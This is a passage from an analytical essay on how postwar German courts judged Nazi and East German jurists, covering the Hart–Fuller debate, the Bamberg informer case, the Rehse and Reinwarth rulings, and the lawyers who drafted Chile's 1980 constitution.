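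Fuller conceded that retroactive statutes are not always sinister, since American legislatures sometimes use them to cure irregularities. He asked his readers to imagine a country in which every law is retroactive. Its ruler tolerates anarchy and announces every six months that whatever has happened so far was legal. Nobody could obey such laws, because they would not exist when people acted. Germany in 1934 did not go that far, but a government that has once declared murders to be lawful executions after the event can do so again, and that threat weakens every other law, including the law against murder.

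Secrecy had a similar effect. Radbruch had mentioned a report that a secret enactment legalised the killings in the concentration camps. Fuller asked whether anyone would seriously want postwar courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws to work out what rights people had had. The regime could also use unpublished instructions to have officials give any published statute an outrageous reading. When even secret instructions were inconvenient, the party acted in the streets and nobody dared to stop it.

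A positivist such as Hart can accept much of this. The Enabling Act required the cabinet to publish its laws in the official gazette, so a secret decree failed Germany's own test of legal validity and Hart did not need to call it law. The Röhm statute is harder for him because the cabinet had the power to pass it and did so openly, which made it law if validity depends only on a law's source.

Fuller then turned to the statutes behind the husband's death sentence. Under a wartime statute of 1938, anyone who *publicly* tried to weaken the people's will to resist its enemies could be sentenced to death. The husband had spoken to his wife at home, but the Nazi courts generally ignored the word "publicly". The other statute, of December 1934, punished malicious remarks about the leadership with imprisonment, not death. It covered private remarks if the speaker should have realised that they would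 reach the public, and it allowed prosecution only on the justice minister's order. Fuller asked whether Hart would accept the Nazi courts' habitual misreading as the true meaning of these laws.

Fuller concluded that the postwar courts could have rejected the statutes on such grounds. In his view, the dictatorship had ceased to have a legal system, because it had only a "tinsel of legal form", its judges disregarded the terms of its laws, its cabinet legalised crimes after they were committed, and its party used terror. He admitted that it was hard to know where to stop, and he wanted to avoid calling the whole dictatorship illegal because voiding twelve years of ordinary decisions would have caused intolerable disruption.

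Hart and Fuller disagreed less about the remedy than their tone suggests. Fuller also preferred a retroactive statute, and pointed out that Radbruch did too. Fuller valued such a statute as a way to mark a break with the past and keep the clean-up separate from the courts' normal work. But victims' relatives were waiting, and he feared that people would take the law into their own hands if the courts did nothing until a statute was passed. He also argued that a retroactive law treats the Nazi statutes as void for its own purposes, so Hart had settled only whether courts or the legislature should do "the dirty work". This argument misses part of Hart's concern, that the state should admit to making an exception.

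Control Council Law No. 10 was already an openly retroactive law, and some German courts used it against informers. *Neue Justiz* (1947), a law journal in the Soviet zone, printed a judgment in which the judges had no qualms about punishing political persecution that had carried no penalty at the time. They reasoned that people who had helped an inhuman regime would misuse the ban on retroactive punishment by invoking it. *Neue Justiz* (1948) described a Dresden ruling that reporting an anti-fascist woman for suspected espionage in 1944 was a crime against humanity. These judges were frank about the retroactivity but, unlike Hart, did not concede that it sacrificed anything.

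Bamberg was in the American zone, where Act No. 22 ruled out retroactive punishment. From May 1949 the new West German constitution banned it too. By the time the Bamberg court ruled that July, Hart's solution of a retroactive law would have required a constitutional amendment.

### What the Bamberg court actually held

Hart and Fuller both wrongly believed that the court had struck the statute down. *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* (Dyzenhaus, 2008) recounts that H. O. Pappe pointed out the mistake soon after their exchange. Hart's footnote cites the German report together with a 1951 summary in the *Harvard Law Review*, and the summary seems to have misled him. The court had described the wife's conduct as "contrary to the sound conscience and sense of justice of all decent human beings", but Hart took the words to describe the statute. Fuller cited the same summary. Gross (2021) still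 repeats the error.

The trial court had acquitted the wife because her husband had broken a valid law and a proper court had convicted him. The appeal court agreed that the statutes were valid and the court-martial lawful, but overturned the acquittal. It reasoned that a report can be unlawful even if it leads to a lawful verdict. The judges had a duty to decide the case before them, but the wife had no duty to report anything. She knew that her husband would face a sentence between a year in prison and death, and she used the court-martial as her instrument. German law calls this indirect perpetration. Kuschnitzki had made the same argument against Puttfarken, and an appeal court in Gera had accepted it in October 1946, in a ruling also printed in *Neue Justiz*.

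The court accepted that a statute could in theory be invalid for violating natural law, but held that these statutes, though grossly unfair, did not violate it, because they only required people to keep silent. It implied that a statute ordering people to do something immoral would be different, and that judges who punished people for refusing to obey it would be acting illegally.

Hart acknowledged the correction in a footnote when he reprinted his essay, and said readers could treat the case as hypothetical. Dyzenhaus finds this reply inadequate. The reply is a fair defence of Hart's argument about candour, since German courts did later declare Nazi enactments void, as in the 1968 citizenship case. But the correction removes his evidence that the court had convicted the informer only by declaring that a statute was not law. It also shows that the Bamberg judges shared his assumption that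 the court-martial had applied valid law.

The reasoning has its own weakness. Like the wife, a neighbour who reports a burglar out of spite has no duty to do so, yet nobody would convict him of depriving the burglar of his liberty. The wickedness of the law the wife used made her report criminal, but the court insisted that this law was valid and that the judges were right to enforce it. Hart could have complained that the court had used a technical doctrine to hide the hard choice.

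In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice reasoned better in a very similar case. It quashed an informer's acquittal because the court-martial that sentenced her husband to death had broken the law. Nazi courts had stretched "publicly" to cover even the smallest circle, but they still required that the speaker could expect his words to spread, and a husband does not normally expect this of his wife. The death sentence was also grossly disproportionate, since a remark between spouses hardly affected military morale, and the court-martial had yielded to official pressure to suppress criticism. Because the court-martial had acted unlawfully, the informer was an accessory to unlawful deprivation of liberty and attempted homicide. She argued that she had trusted the court-martial and, as a woman without higher education, could not have known better. The Federal Court of Justice replied that ordinary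 people knew how often courts then denied a fair trial.

### What each view means for a jurist's guilt

Hart would accept a judge's claim that the statute was law and still hold him morally to blame for applying it, because he should have refused, resigned or found some pretext for leniency. The same goes for the official who drafted the statute. But moral blame is not enough to punish either man for work that was lawful at the time. For that, the state needs a retroactive statute, and it must admit that it is making an exception.

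Dyzenhaus objects that "too evil to be obeyed" is advice for citizens. On Hart's own theory, judges hold the legal system together by applying whatever rules it recognises as valid, so a judge who refuses to apply them is no longer acting as a judge. *Radbruch and Hart on the Grudge Informer* (Mertens, 2002) similarly concludes that Hart never dealt with Radbruch's main concern, the legal position of judges. The objection shows that Hart offers judges little guidance, but it does not clear them of blame, because the duties of an office can be outweighed and a judge can resign.

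Hart could also have given more weight to cases in which the law left the judge a choice. He described a Nazi judge who picks the sentence that will best terrorise the public, and called this an intelligent decision that served an evil aim. A judge who chose death when he could have chosen prison cannot say that the statute forced him. Pappe went further and denied that terror was a legal purpose. The old criminal code was still largely in force, judges were officially independent, and the regime never enacted a rule that courts should follow the government's wishes.

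Fuller thought the court-martial judges had failed as lawyers because they ignored a word in the statute and imposed a penalty that the facts could not support. This charge is easier to prove than wickedness, because a later court can compare the judgment with the statute. It also doesn't depend on his larger claim that the Nazi system had ceased to be law. The Federal Court of Justice made essentially the same charge in 1952 without declaring any statute void, and Hart could have accepted it too.

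Fuller's standards are less effective against wicked laws that are competently drafted. The law of July 1933 that banned new parties was public, short and clear, it applied to future acts, and the courts could enforce it exactly as written. Fuller's answer was that contempt for legal form was worst where the regime's aims were worst, and that ordinary private law showed no comparable decline. But the Civil Code treated legal capacity, the ability to hold rights, as ending only at death, and Gross describes how judges denied it to Jews by likening them to the dead, without any change in the text. This supports Fuller's link between evil aims and bad legal craft but undermines his claim about private law.

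The link is at most a tendency, however. Hart remarked that Fuller's principles were "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity", but Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, finds that Hart never gave a clear answer on whether they are necessary to law or have moral weight. A drafter who wrote a clear, published and forward-looking statute of persecution would have met the standards of his craft, so a court or critic who condemns him has to object to the statute's purpose.

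## West German courts: guilt only for knowingly bending the law

West German prosecutors charged some Nazi judges, but no professional judge received a final conviction in a West German court for perversion of law over a sentence passed under Hitler. Yet in 1952 the Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest criminal court, had ruled that a court-martial broke the law by condemning an informer's husband, which seemed to imply that the members of such a court-martial were guilty too. Two rulings the same court gave in 1956 explain much of the lack of convictions.

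### What a prosecutor had to prove

Under the Criminal Code of 1871, judges, officials and arbitrators could commit perversion of law when they conducted or decided a case. A prosecutor might also want to charge a judge with homicide for a wrongful death sentence. In 1956 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that courts could punish a judge for killing or unlawful imprisonment only if he had also committed perversion of law. German lawyers call this the blocking effect of the offence. Radbruch had proposed the same link ten years earlier.

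The court then defined intent narrowly. In German criminal law, a person usually acts intentionally if he sees that his act may cause the harm and accepts that risk. For perversion of law, however, the court required the judge to have known that his decision was unlawful. A judge was not guilty if he thought his decision might be unlawful but did not care, or if he sincerely believed that the law entitled him to send the regime's enemies to their deaths.

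Convictions became even harder to win in May 1960, when the statute of limitations expired for manslaughter committed under the Nazis. German law treats an intentional killing as murder only if it has an aggravating feature, such as base motives, and otherwise as manslaughter. Prosecutors therefore also had to show that the judge had acted from base motives.

Suppose two judges voted to execute a man for a joke about Hitler. The first thought the penalty monstrous but feared the presiding judge. The second thought the man deserved to die. Under the 1956 test, only the first had perverted the law, although most people would think the second at least as dangerous. In practice, the first judge also escaped conviction as long as he never told a court what he had thought.

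### Why judges have this protection

The court justified the blocking effect with a serious argument, the need to protect judicial independence. Every prison sentence deprives someone of liberty, so without special protection, anyone whose conviction was overturned could accuse the judge of unlawful imprisonment. A new government could also prosecute judges whose rulings it disliked. Judges who feared this would try to please whoever was likely to hold power next, at the expense of the parties before them.

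There is also a decent argument for requiring knowledge. Judges often decide doubtful questions, and a conscientious judge realizes that the reading he rejects may be right. If seeing that possibility and ruling anyway were enough for guilt, the most careful judges would run the greatest risk of conviction.

This second argument protects judges who were in doubt about the law. The Nazi judges mostly claimed that they had been certain, because they had accepted the regime's view of its enemies. Judicial independence doesn't require a court to excuse that certainty, since a judge who adopts the government's aims as his own has given up his independence. In 1974 West Germany's parliament dropped the stricter intent requirement. After that, it was enough that a judge accepted that he might be bending the law. The blocking effect survived the reform, and the Federal Court of Justice still relied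 on it in the 1990s.

### The SS court at Flossenbürg

On 8 April 1945, a month before Germany surrendered, an SS court met in the concentration camp at Flossenbürg in Bavaria. Otto Thorbeck, an SS judge, presided, and the SS officer Walter Huppenkothen prosecuted. The five accused included the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer and Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the former head of military intelligence, both members of the resistance against Hitler. The camp commandant sat on the bench beside Thorbeck, and the accused had no defence counsel. The court condemned all five to death, and the SS hanged them the next morning.

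The Federal Court of Justice heard the case three times. It twice ordered a new trial, first in Munich and then in Augsburg, where the judges convicted both men in 1955 as accessories to murder. On 19 June 1956 the Federal Court acquitted Thorbeck. It upheld Huppenkothen's conviction only because he had let the executions go ahead without the required confirmation of the verdicts, leaving him with a six-year sentence.

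The court started from every state's right to defend its existence. It reasoned that the resistance members had broken treason laws in force at the time, and that nobody could now reproach a judge who had tried them in a regular procedure and found them guilty. It found no proof that Thorbeck had seen the trial as a sham. The judges thereby accepted that an SS judge could have mistaken a hearing in a concentration camp, with the commandant on the bench and nobody to speak for the accused, for a proper trial. That goes further than acquitting a man because the court can't establish what he was thinking.

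They were also defending a verdict that had already been annulled. In 1996 a Berlin court established that a Bavarian statute of May 1946 had annulled Bonhoeffer's sentence. The annulment proves nothing about what Thorbeck knew in 1945, but it shows that Bavaria's legislature considered such verdicts obviously unjust ten years before the Federal Court of Justice acquitted him.

The Marxist daily junge Welt, in a hostile 2020 account of the case, notes that the judges in 1956 were not the ones who had sent it back for retrial. It also cites the political scientist Joachim Perels, who saw the proceedings as a step-by-step justification of Nazi justice. The change of judges may help explain the result, but it doesn't show why the new judges thought as they did.

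### The Rehse case

Hans-Joachim Rehse was a professional judge at the People's Court, which Hitler had set up in 1934 to try political crimes. He sat beside its president, Roland Freisler. Prosecutors held Rehse responsible for 250 death sentences, according to a JTA news report from the time, *See Possibility of Legal Precedent in Freeing of Former Nazi Judge*. In 1967 the regional court in Berlin sentenced him to five years as an accessory to murder, treating Freisler as the murderer.

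The Federal Court of Justice overturned Rehse's conviction on 30 April 1968. According to lecture slides from Universität Mainz (2023), the court reasoned that a judge is independent and has the same vote as his colleagues, so Rehse could only have been a perpetrator, not Freisler's accessory. The court also held that, if his acts were punishable at all, the time limit for prosecution had expired for every offence except murder, which required that Rehse himself had base motives.

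This correctly describes how a panel of judges should work. A judge who votes for a death sentence has decided it, and calling him a helper understates his part. But according to the slides, the Federal Court of Justice left out the peculiarities of the proceedings. Freisler shouted at defendants and dominated his colleagues. The court credited Rehse with independence he had hardly used, which made him harder to convict.

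According to the slides, the judges had discussed beforehand whether the People's Court's verdicts were unlawful, but their ruling did not address this. They had considered how the People's Court interpreted the word "publicly", whether the death penalty was proportionate, and whether there had been procedural errors. In 1952, their court had faulted the court-martial on the first two points. A ruling on those points would have established that Rehse's court had broken the regime's own statutes, whatever he believed about them.

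At the retrial in December 1968 a Berlin court under Ernst-Jürgen Oske acquitted Rehse. JTA reported that the prosecution had failed to prove he deliberately "bent" the law. Oske argued, much as the Federal Court of Justice had in 1956, that even the Nazi state had a right to preserve itself, and that it had needed to fight defeatism in a life-and-death war. The court also accepted that Rehse might have been taken in by the regime's legal ideology. Critics replied that he had trained as a lawyer before 1933 and had the experience to recognise the People's Court for what it was. The prosecutors appealed, but Rehse died in 1969 before a higher court could rule. In 1984 Berlin prosecutors charged another former People's Court judge, Paul Reimers, who killed himself before his trial.

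Christiane Wilke writes in *Gespenstisches Erbe* (2013) that no professional judge or prosecutor of the Nazi period was convicted of perversion of law. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in 1995 for the People's Court and for the judges of the special courts and courts-martial. In the same judgment it mentioned a very small number of convictions of Nazi judges and prosecutors, probably for other offences or in early postwar trials. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg had convicted ten leading jurists of the regime in what became known as the Judges' Trial, but most were free within a few years.

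### East German judges after 1990

After reunification, the same court ruled on judges who had served the East German dictatorship. In December 1993 the Federal Court of Justice held that the offence of perverting the law had to be read narrowly in these cases, because the judges had acted in a different legal system. In September 1995 it confirmed that West German courts could nevertheless try them, since the criminal codes of both states punished perversion of law in order to protect the administration of justice. The East German code required a judge to have broken the law knowingly, so the prosecution still had to prove knowledge.

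The court described three kinds of case that could lead to a conviction:

- The judge stretched a criminal statute beyond what it covered.
- The sentence was intolerably out of proportion to the act.
- The conduct of the proceedings gravely violated human rights.

In each case the injustice had to be obvious and arbitrary by East German law and by the values that prevailed there at the time. The court did not want to judge people by a constitution they had never lived under.

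The most important of these cases concerned Hans Reinwarth, a hosiery worker whom the Nazis had held in a concentration camp and then sent to the front in a mine-clearing unit. East Germany trained him as a "people's judge" in 1948. He refused for reasons of conscience to take part in the Waldheim trials of 1950, in which East German courts sentenced thousands of people in summary proceedings. From 1954 he sat on the East German Supreme Court, and in 1955 and 1956 he agreed to four death sentences for espionage. Two of the men were executed, and the other two sentences were commuted to life imprisonment.

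One of the executed men had recorded Soviet vehicle movements on a road for British intelligence, for 25 West German marks a month, and later worked as a courier. The Federal Court of Justice (1995) found that he had never come near an important state secret. In the other execution case, the East German court wrote in its judgment that peace-loving humanity could protect itself from such people only by exterminating them. Reinwarth admitted that some passages of that judgment were in the style of Freisler, and said that the presiding judge had inserted them.

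The East German courts had based the charges on Article 6 of the 1949 constitution, which made "incitement to boycott" a crime without stating a penalty. The Federal Court of Justice thought the article far too vague to be a criminal statute, but it did not fault Reinwarth for applying it, because the East German Supreme Court had ordered judges to do so in 1950. It faulted him for the choice of the death penalty, because the article had always left judges free to impose a lesser sentence.

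The last trial, which had four defendants, shows most clearly where the court drew the line. The court counted the two death sentences as perversion of law. It also condemned an eight-year sentence for a man who had told two colleagues about a job offer in the West, which led them to move there. But it accepted the life sentence for a typist who had reported on police buildings and passed on the names of scientists, and who died in prison within the year. It called that sentence wholly inappropriate by the standards of a state under the rule of law, yet thought an East German judge of the time could still have believed it justified.

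Reinwarth had admitted that he thought the sentences excessive, and in one case grossly unfair, so his knowledge was easy to prove. The court nevertheless also considered judges without such scruples, which is the problem raised by the two judges who condemn a man for a joke. It held that a judge who knows all the facts that make his decision unlawful also intends to break the law, even if he thinks reasons of state excuse him or obeys his rulers so blindly that he takes their will for law. Otherwise, the court said, a convinced offender would be better off than a man like Reinwarth, who had kept some feeling for humanity.

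After the change, judges' protection depended on the gravity of what they did rather than on their state of mind. Only flagrant injustice now counts as perversion of law, and the court found it hard to imagine a professional judge failing to notice it. I think this is better, because a later court can compare a sentence with the facts in the file, whereas evidence of a judge's sincerity comes mostly from the judge. The drawback is that judges go unpunished for severe but less extreme sentences, such as the typist's. In a July 1999 ruling on the persecution of Jehovah's Witnesses, the court still allowed exceptions to the presumption of knowledge in individual cases tried after a very long time.

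Few East German jurists went to prison. According to Wilke, by 1999 there had been 224 proceedings for perversion of law against 274 defendants, but only 59 had ended in a judgment, of which 32 were acquittals. Of the 27 jurists found guilty, 23 received suspended prison sentences and two had to serve theirs.

### What the court said about its own record

In Reinwarth's case, the Federal Court of Justice condemned its earlier treatment of Nazi judges. It wrote that courts applying the new criteria in the 1950s would have had to convict many former Nazi judges of perversion of law together with homicide, often in much graver cases than Reinwarth's. It called the lack of such convictions a "momentous failure" of West German criminal justice and attributed it mainly to an excessively narrow reading of the intent requirement. It accepted that its own rulings, including those of 1956 and 1968,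 had contributed substantially.

When Reinwarth voted for the death sentences, West Germany was leaving Nazi judges alone, and some of them were still on the bench. Forty years later he was convicted under a test that nobody had applied to them. The time limit for prosecuting Nazi crimes had begun to run by 1945 at the latest, but the court held that the limit for his crimes had not run in East Germany, because the leadership had wanted these death sentences and would never have allowed a prosecution. The court held that the earlier failure to punish Nazi judges gave him no right to the same leniency, but conceded that he could hardly be expected to find this just. It upheld his sentence of three years and nine months and gave the history as one reason for accepting so mild a penalty.

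Wilke argues that the court was preoccupied with the Nazi judges who were not on trial, and that this distracted it from Reinwarth. Wilke has a point, since Reinwarth had confessed and the court did not need to decide how to treat a judge who sincerely believed he was right. But the judgment would have been much harder to defend if the court had convicted Reinwarth, a former concentration camp prisoner, of judicial killing without mentioning the Nazi judges it had spared.

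### Annulling the judgments

Even if a judge is never convicted, parliament can annul his judgment without anyone having to prove what he knew. In 1985 the West German parliament resolved that the People's Court had been an instrument of terror and that its decisions had no legal effect. But a resolution is not a statute, and the legal position of many other victims remained uncertain.

A federal statute of August 1998 annulled all criminal judgments passed after 30 January 1933 that violated elementary ideas of justice in order to enforce or maintain the Nazi regime for political, military, racial, religious or ideological reasons. It expressly named the People's Court and the drumhead courts of 1945. An annex listed dozens of laws and decrees whose use marked a judgment as unjust, among them the 1941 ordinance against Poles and Jews. Parliament added the convictions of deserters and of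 homosexual men in 2002, and those for "war treason" in 2009. East German victims waited a much shorter time, because a rehabilitation law of 1992 already treated convictions under Article 6 as incompatible with the rule of law.

The 1998 statute comes close to what Radbruch had wanted, because the legislature, rather than individual judges, declared which judgments were too unjust to stand. It also meets Hart's demand for candour, since parliament openly changed the legal effect of past decisions. The statute punished nobody, so it did not violate the ban on retroactive punishment, but it also did not hold the judges, most of whom were dead by then, accountable for their verdicts.

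### Who staffed the postwar courts and the ministry

Many of the judges who developed the lenient doctrine had worked under Hitler. Wilke reports that 80 per cent of the judges at the early Federal Court of Justice had served the Nazi state. That service could mean anything from a junior post in a civil court to a seat on a special court, so little can be inferred about individual guilt from the figure alone.

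The most thorough recent study of the court is Kißener and Roth (2025), in *Justiz im Umbruch*, a two-volume history of its staff and rulings in roughly its first fifteen years. Their chapter *Das Personal* examines the committee that chose the judges, which consisted of the justice ministers of the German states and an equal number of members elected by parliament. The framers of the constitution had hoped that it would produce a judiciary loyal to democracy. Two members reported on each candidate's file, and the committee then voted without officially interviewing anyone. Ministers often sent deputies or stayed away, and some members came in for a single vote and left.

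The committee sometimes blocked compromised candidates, as it was meant to. In 1953 the Social Democrat Otto Heinrich Greve stopped the appointment of Joseph Schafheutle, a senior official in the Justice Ministry, by pointing to what he had published under the Nazis. But Kißener and Roth note that other men with comparable records got through. Some of the leniency came from former Nazis looking after one another, and some came from people the Nazis had persecuted. Rudolf Katz, a member of the committee, had fled to the United States in 1933 because the Nazis persecuted him as a Jew. As justice minister of Schleswig-Holstein, he brought heavily compromised jurists back into service because he thought the new state could not do without them.

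The pattern was similar in the Justice Ministry. *Die Akte Rosenburg* (Görtemaker and Safferling 2016), a study the ministry commissioned, examined 170 lawyers who held senior positions there between 1949 and 1973. Ninety of them had belonged to the Nazi Party and 34 to the SA. In 1957, former party members made up 77 per cent of the senior staff, a higher share than when the ministry was founded.

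One of these officials, Eduard Dreher, had demanded death sentences as a prosecutor at the special court in Innsbruck. He was in charge of criminal law reform at the ministry when it prepared a technical law on administrative offences, which parliament passed in 1968. An inconspicuous clause in that law reduced the maximum penalty for accessories to murder who had no base motives of their own. This shortened the time limit for prosecuting them, so many accessories to Nazi murders could no longer be tried. Historians have long suspected that Dreher intended this, but nobody has found a document that proves it.

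Other institutions have since opened their files. FAZ (2020) reported that Martin Borowsky, who researched the judges of the Federal Labour Court, regarded about half of them as considerably or severely compromised. The Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Verwandlung durch Recht* (2026) announced a study of the Federal Constitutional Court, which has long been considered untainted because it was founded in 1951 without a predecessor.

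None of this proves that a judge's past determined his rulings. Radbruch, a victim of the regime, had also doubted that its judges meant to pervert the law. But judges who had mostly served the same state had good reason to find it plausible that a colleague had acted in good faith.

In 2021 parliament amended the German Judiciary Act, which regulates legal training. Since January 2022, universities have had to address the injustice of the Nazi regime and the East German dictatorship when teaching the compulsory subjects.

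## Chile's 1980 constitution and the lawyers who wrote it

The lawyers who prepared Chile's 1980 constitution wrote rules for General Augusto Pinochet's military government but sentenced nobody, whereas most of the jurists tried in German courts had applied law to particular people. The constitution is still in force, though much amended. Judging its drafters requires looking at what the text allowed the dictatorship to do and what it later stopped elected governments from doing.

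The coup of 11 September 1973 overthrew Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had won the presidency three years earlier with 36 per cent of the vote. The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police formed a junta, which took over the executive and legislative powers and claimed the constituent power, the power to make a constitution. In December 1974 a decree law declared that any earlier junta decree that conflicted with the 1925 constitution had amended it. Article 2 of the Enabling Act had given Hitler's cabinet a similar freedom to override the constitution, but Chile's junta granted this freedom to itself.

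### The Ortúzar Commission

At its first official meeting, on 13 September, the junta put Jaime Guzmán in charge of studying a new constitution. He was 27 and taught law at the Catholic University in Santiago. The resulting commission first met on 24 September under Enrique Ortúzar, a former justice minister, and held 417 sessions before it finished in October 1978. Rinke and Kressel (2022) report in *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence* that the commission's orders were to rid Chile of the "Marxist cancer".

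When the armed forces took power in September 1973, they announced that they would hold it only as long as circumstances required, and the Christian Democrats, who had opposed Allende, expected them to restore the 1925 constitution. *Jaime Guzmán, Gremialismo, and the Ideological Origins of the 1980 Constitution* (Castro 2022) discusses a memorandum in which Guzmán advised the junta against this. He wrote that the government could be a parenthesis in Chile's history and hand power back to the old parties, but he wanted it to open a new stage and build a civic movement that would support it now and win majorities once elections returned.

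The commission's eight members ranged from the right to the Christian Democrats. Ortúzar and Guzmán were independents close to Jorge Alessandri, a conservative former president. Sergio Díez and Gustavo Lorca had sat in Congress for the right-wing National Party. Alicia Romo belonged to Guzmán's movement, and Jorge Ovalle came from a small party that had split from the centrist Radicals. Enrique Evans, who had taught Guzmán, and Alejandro Silva Bascuñán were Christian Democrats and professors of constitutional law. Nobody represented Allende's coalition, which had won more than two fifths of the vote in March 1973.

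The official minutes record real arguments. Quevedo (2025), in *Disputa ideológica en la Comisión Ortúzar*, found an authoritarian majority around Guzmán, Ortúzar and Díez, and a moderate minority initially made up of Evans, Silva Bascuñán and Ovalle. He chose debates in which the members disagreed, so his study may make the commission look more divided than it usually was. The moderates also wanted to keep Marxist parties from power, but they objected to punishing people for their ideas.

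Ortúzar proposed barring anyone who professed an ideology contrary to democracy from owning or running a media outlet. Evans called this a witch-hunt, and Silva Bascuñán feared that such precautions would make the members look like people who did not believe in democracy. Ortúzar dropped the clause at the next session. Guzmán then proposed a ban on spreading doctrines contrary to the principles in the constitution's first chapter. Evans warned that this could harm workers with legitimate claims against their employers, and when the majority accepted the proposal he called it a "monstrosity". Guzmán's proposal was the forerunner of Article 8, which outlawed acts intended to spread doctrines that attacked the family, advocated violence or were based on class struggle.

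Evans and Silva Bascuñán resigned in March 1977, after the government banned the parties it had suspended since the coup, including their own. Guzmán said in an interview with Illanes (1987), in *Líderes políticos de cara al futuro*, that the commission's own work had not caused the resignations, and that the government's signals about where it was heading had troubled both men. Ovalle lost his seat two months later. He attributed this to his opposition to the future Article 8, but the political scientist Carlos Huneeus thinks it was because he advised General Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander and Pinochet's main rival in the junta.

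The new members were Juan de Dios Carmona, a former Christian Democrat who now supported the regime, and two professors of constitutional law, Luz Bulnes and Raúl Bertelsen. Bertelsen told the commission that democracy was only an instrument, and that people put aside an instrument that does not work. Bulnes was more independent, and objected to giving the Central Bank control of exchange-rate policy and to forbidding the state to borrow from it, because she ranked political considerations above economic ones. The majority sided with the regime's economic ministers.

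### Guzmán's share in the text

Chileans often call Guzmán the father of the constitution, but scholars disagree about how much of it was his. The philosopher Renato Cristi describes him as the regime's "statesman", who in practice decided the content of the state. The historian Gonzalo Vial names Ortúzar, Alessandri, Guzmán and Sergio Fernández, the interior minister in 1980, as the key figures. Robert Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), calls Guzmán the regime's chief constitutional adviser and public ideologue through the early 1980s. Castro prefers "main architect" to "father", because others also worked on the text.

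Guzmán wrote most of the Declaration of Principles that the junta issued six months after the coup, and he helped write the 1977 speech in which Pinochet promised an "authoritarian, protected" democracy. The constitution's first article contains a doctrine that his student movement, *gremialismo*, had taught since 1967. The doctrine held that the state should leave universities, unions and other "intermediate groups" to run their own affairs. It also held that the state should do only what individuals and such groups could not do well enough themselves, a principle known as subsidiarity. Guzmán used this principle to justify shrinking the state's role in the economy, education and health care.

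But he also lost votes. He wanted the constitution to condemn abortion and euthanasia explicitly, but his colleagues agreed only to a sentence saying that the law protects the life of the unborn.

The commission's minutes make it easier to assign responsibility to its members than to the judges on a German bench, who voted in secret. But the minutes cover only part of Guzmán's work. He also advised the junta and its ministers until 1982, and he told Illanes that some of this advice had to stay confidential.

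### The junta's revision and the 1980 plebiscite

In 1978 the commission's draft went to the Council of State, an honorary body to which Alessandri belonged. Rinke and Kressel write that the Council removed many of the authoritarian clauses and insisted that the armed forces must obey the elected president. It also wanted a fixed timetable for the transition, initially limited to five years.

In July 1980 the draft returned to the junta, which hastily revised it with Guzmán and Fernández. They restored the text's authoritarian character, and Pinochet extended the transition to as long as sixteen years. According to Barros, Pinochet had tried to concentrate executive and legislative power in himself, but the navy and air force commanders stopped him. Barros describes the constitution as the compromise that ended this conflict, which is why it left the junta's structure unchanged.

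Voters had about a month to consider the text before the plebiscite of 11 September 1980. According to the official result, 67.04 per cent approved it. The conditions of the vote make that figure unreliable:

- The junta had scrapped the electoral registers after the coup, so nobody could check afterwards whether people had voted more than once.
- Blank ballots counted as votes in favour.
- Parties were illegal and a state of emergency was in force, so the opposition could hardly campaign.
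- Government appointees controlled the count.
- Hundreds of thousands of exiles could not vote.

Opposition politicians filed a formal complaint about irregularities at polling stations, but the national counting board rejected it. Rinke and Kressel think that most voters probably approved the constitution, but deny that this made it legitimate. They call the vote "political blackmail" because the regime offered a terrorised population only one way out of dictatorship. Without voter registers, no one can reconstruct the size of any fraud. Even an honest count could not show how people would have voted without fear, and the Reichstag's vote on the Enabling Act has the same problem.

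### The permanent articles

The drafters wrote the permanent articles for the time after military rule. Four features limited what an elected government could do:

- **The Senate** was to have 35 members, of whom voters would elect only 26. The Supreme Court would choose two of its former judges and a former comptroller general, the official who checks the legality of government acts. The National Security Council would choose four former military and police commanders, and the president a former minister and a former university rector. Under the 1925 constitution, voters had elected every senator, as *El Senado en las Constituciones de 1925 y 1980* (2025) explains. It also objects that the nine would generally know little about legislation and would often be very old.
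- **The National Security Council** consisted of the president, the heads of the Senate and the Supreme Court, and the four commanders, who thus had a majority. It could formally object to anything that it thought endangered the institutional order or national security. The president needed its consent to dismiss a commander before his four-year term ended.
- **The Constitutional Court** could block bills and ban parties under Article 8. The National Security Council appointed two of its seven judges.
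- **Special majorities** protected the constitution and the "organic" laws that filled in its details on subjects such as elections, education and the Central Bank. An organic law at first needed three fifths of all members of each chamber, and after 1989 four sevenths.

These features reinforced one another. The commanders dominated the council, which chose senators and judges, and those senators could help block the majorities needed to change any of this.

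### The transitory provisions

The transitory provisions postponed most of the permanent system until the end of the 1980s. They named Pinochet president for an eight-year term from March 1981 and exempted him from the rule against immediate re-election. Chile would have no Congress during this term, and the junta would continue to make the laws.

Towards the end of the term, the four commanders had to agree on a single candidate, whom voters could only accept or reject. If they accepted Pinochet, he would govern until 1997. If they rejected him, he would stay for one more year and then have to hold competitive elections.

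Transitory provision 24 gave the president further powers whenever he declared a threat to internal peace. He could have people arrested for up to five days, or longer in terrorism cases. He could also restrict meetings and new publications, banish people to another part of the country for up to three months, or expel them from Chile. Those affected could not appeal to a court and could only ask the authority that issued the order to reconsider it. The Reichstag fire decree of 1933 had suspended similar rights, but it was presented as an emergency measure, while Chile's drafters put these powers into a constitution.

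The legal theories used to answer the German cases give mixed results when applied to Chile's 1980 constitution. Provision 24 would have met several of Fuller's requirements, since it was public, clear and forward-looking. Radbruch's formula fits it better, because leaving someone with no judge to appeal to comes close to intolerable injustice. The clause that named Pinochet openly broke the principle of treating equals equally, but few people would call that alone extreme injustice. Hart could have accepted the whole constitution as law if Chilean officials recognised the junta's power to make one.

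In 1987 Guzmán defended the transitory provisions to Illanes, saying that they permitted a gradual transition to full democracy, although they did not encourage it as much as he would have liked. He conceded that some articles could disturb the transition if the authorities misused them.

### Whether the constitution bound the dictatorship

Barros makes the best case for the constitution. Political theorists since Thomas Hobbes and Jean Bodin have mostly held that a dictator cannot bind himself, because he can change or break any rule that restricts him. Barros accepts this for a lone ruler but argues that Pinochet was never one. The three armed services had always been separate, and their commanders wanted rules to stop any one service from dominating the others. In 1974 and 1975 they gave Pinochet the presidency but required unanimity for new laws, so he could not rewrite the rules without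 the other commanders' agreement.

The 1980 constitution added limits on the junta as a whole. The junta could no longer amend the constitution without approval in a plebiscite. A Constitutional Court, which began operating during the dictatorship, had to review every organic law before it took effect. Barros concludes that the constitution "began to grow apart from its makers".

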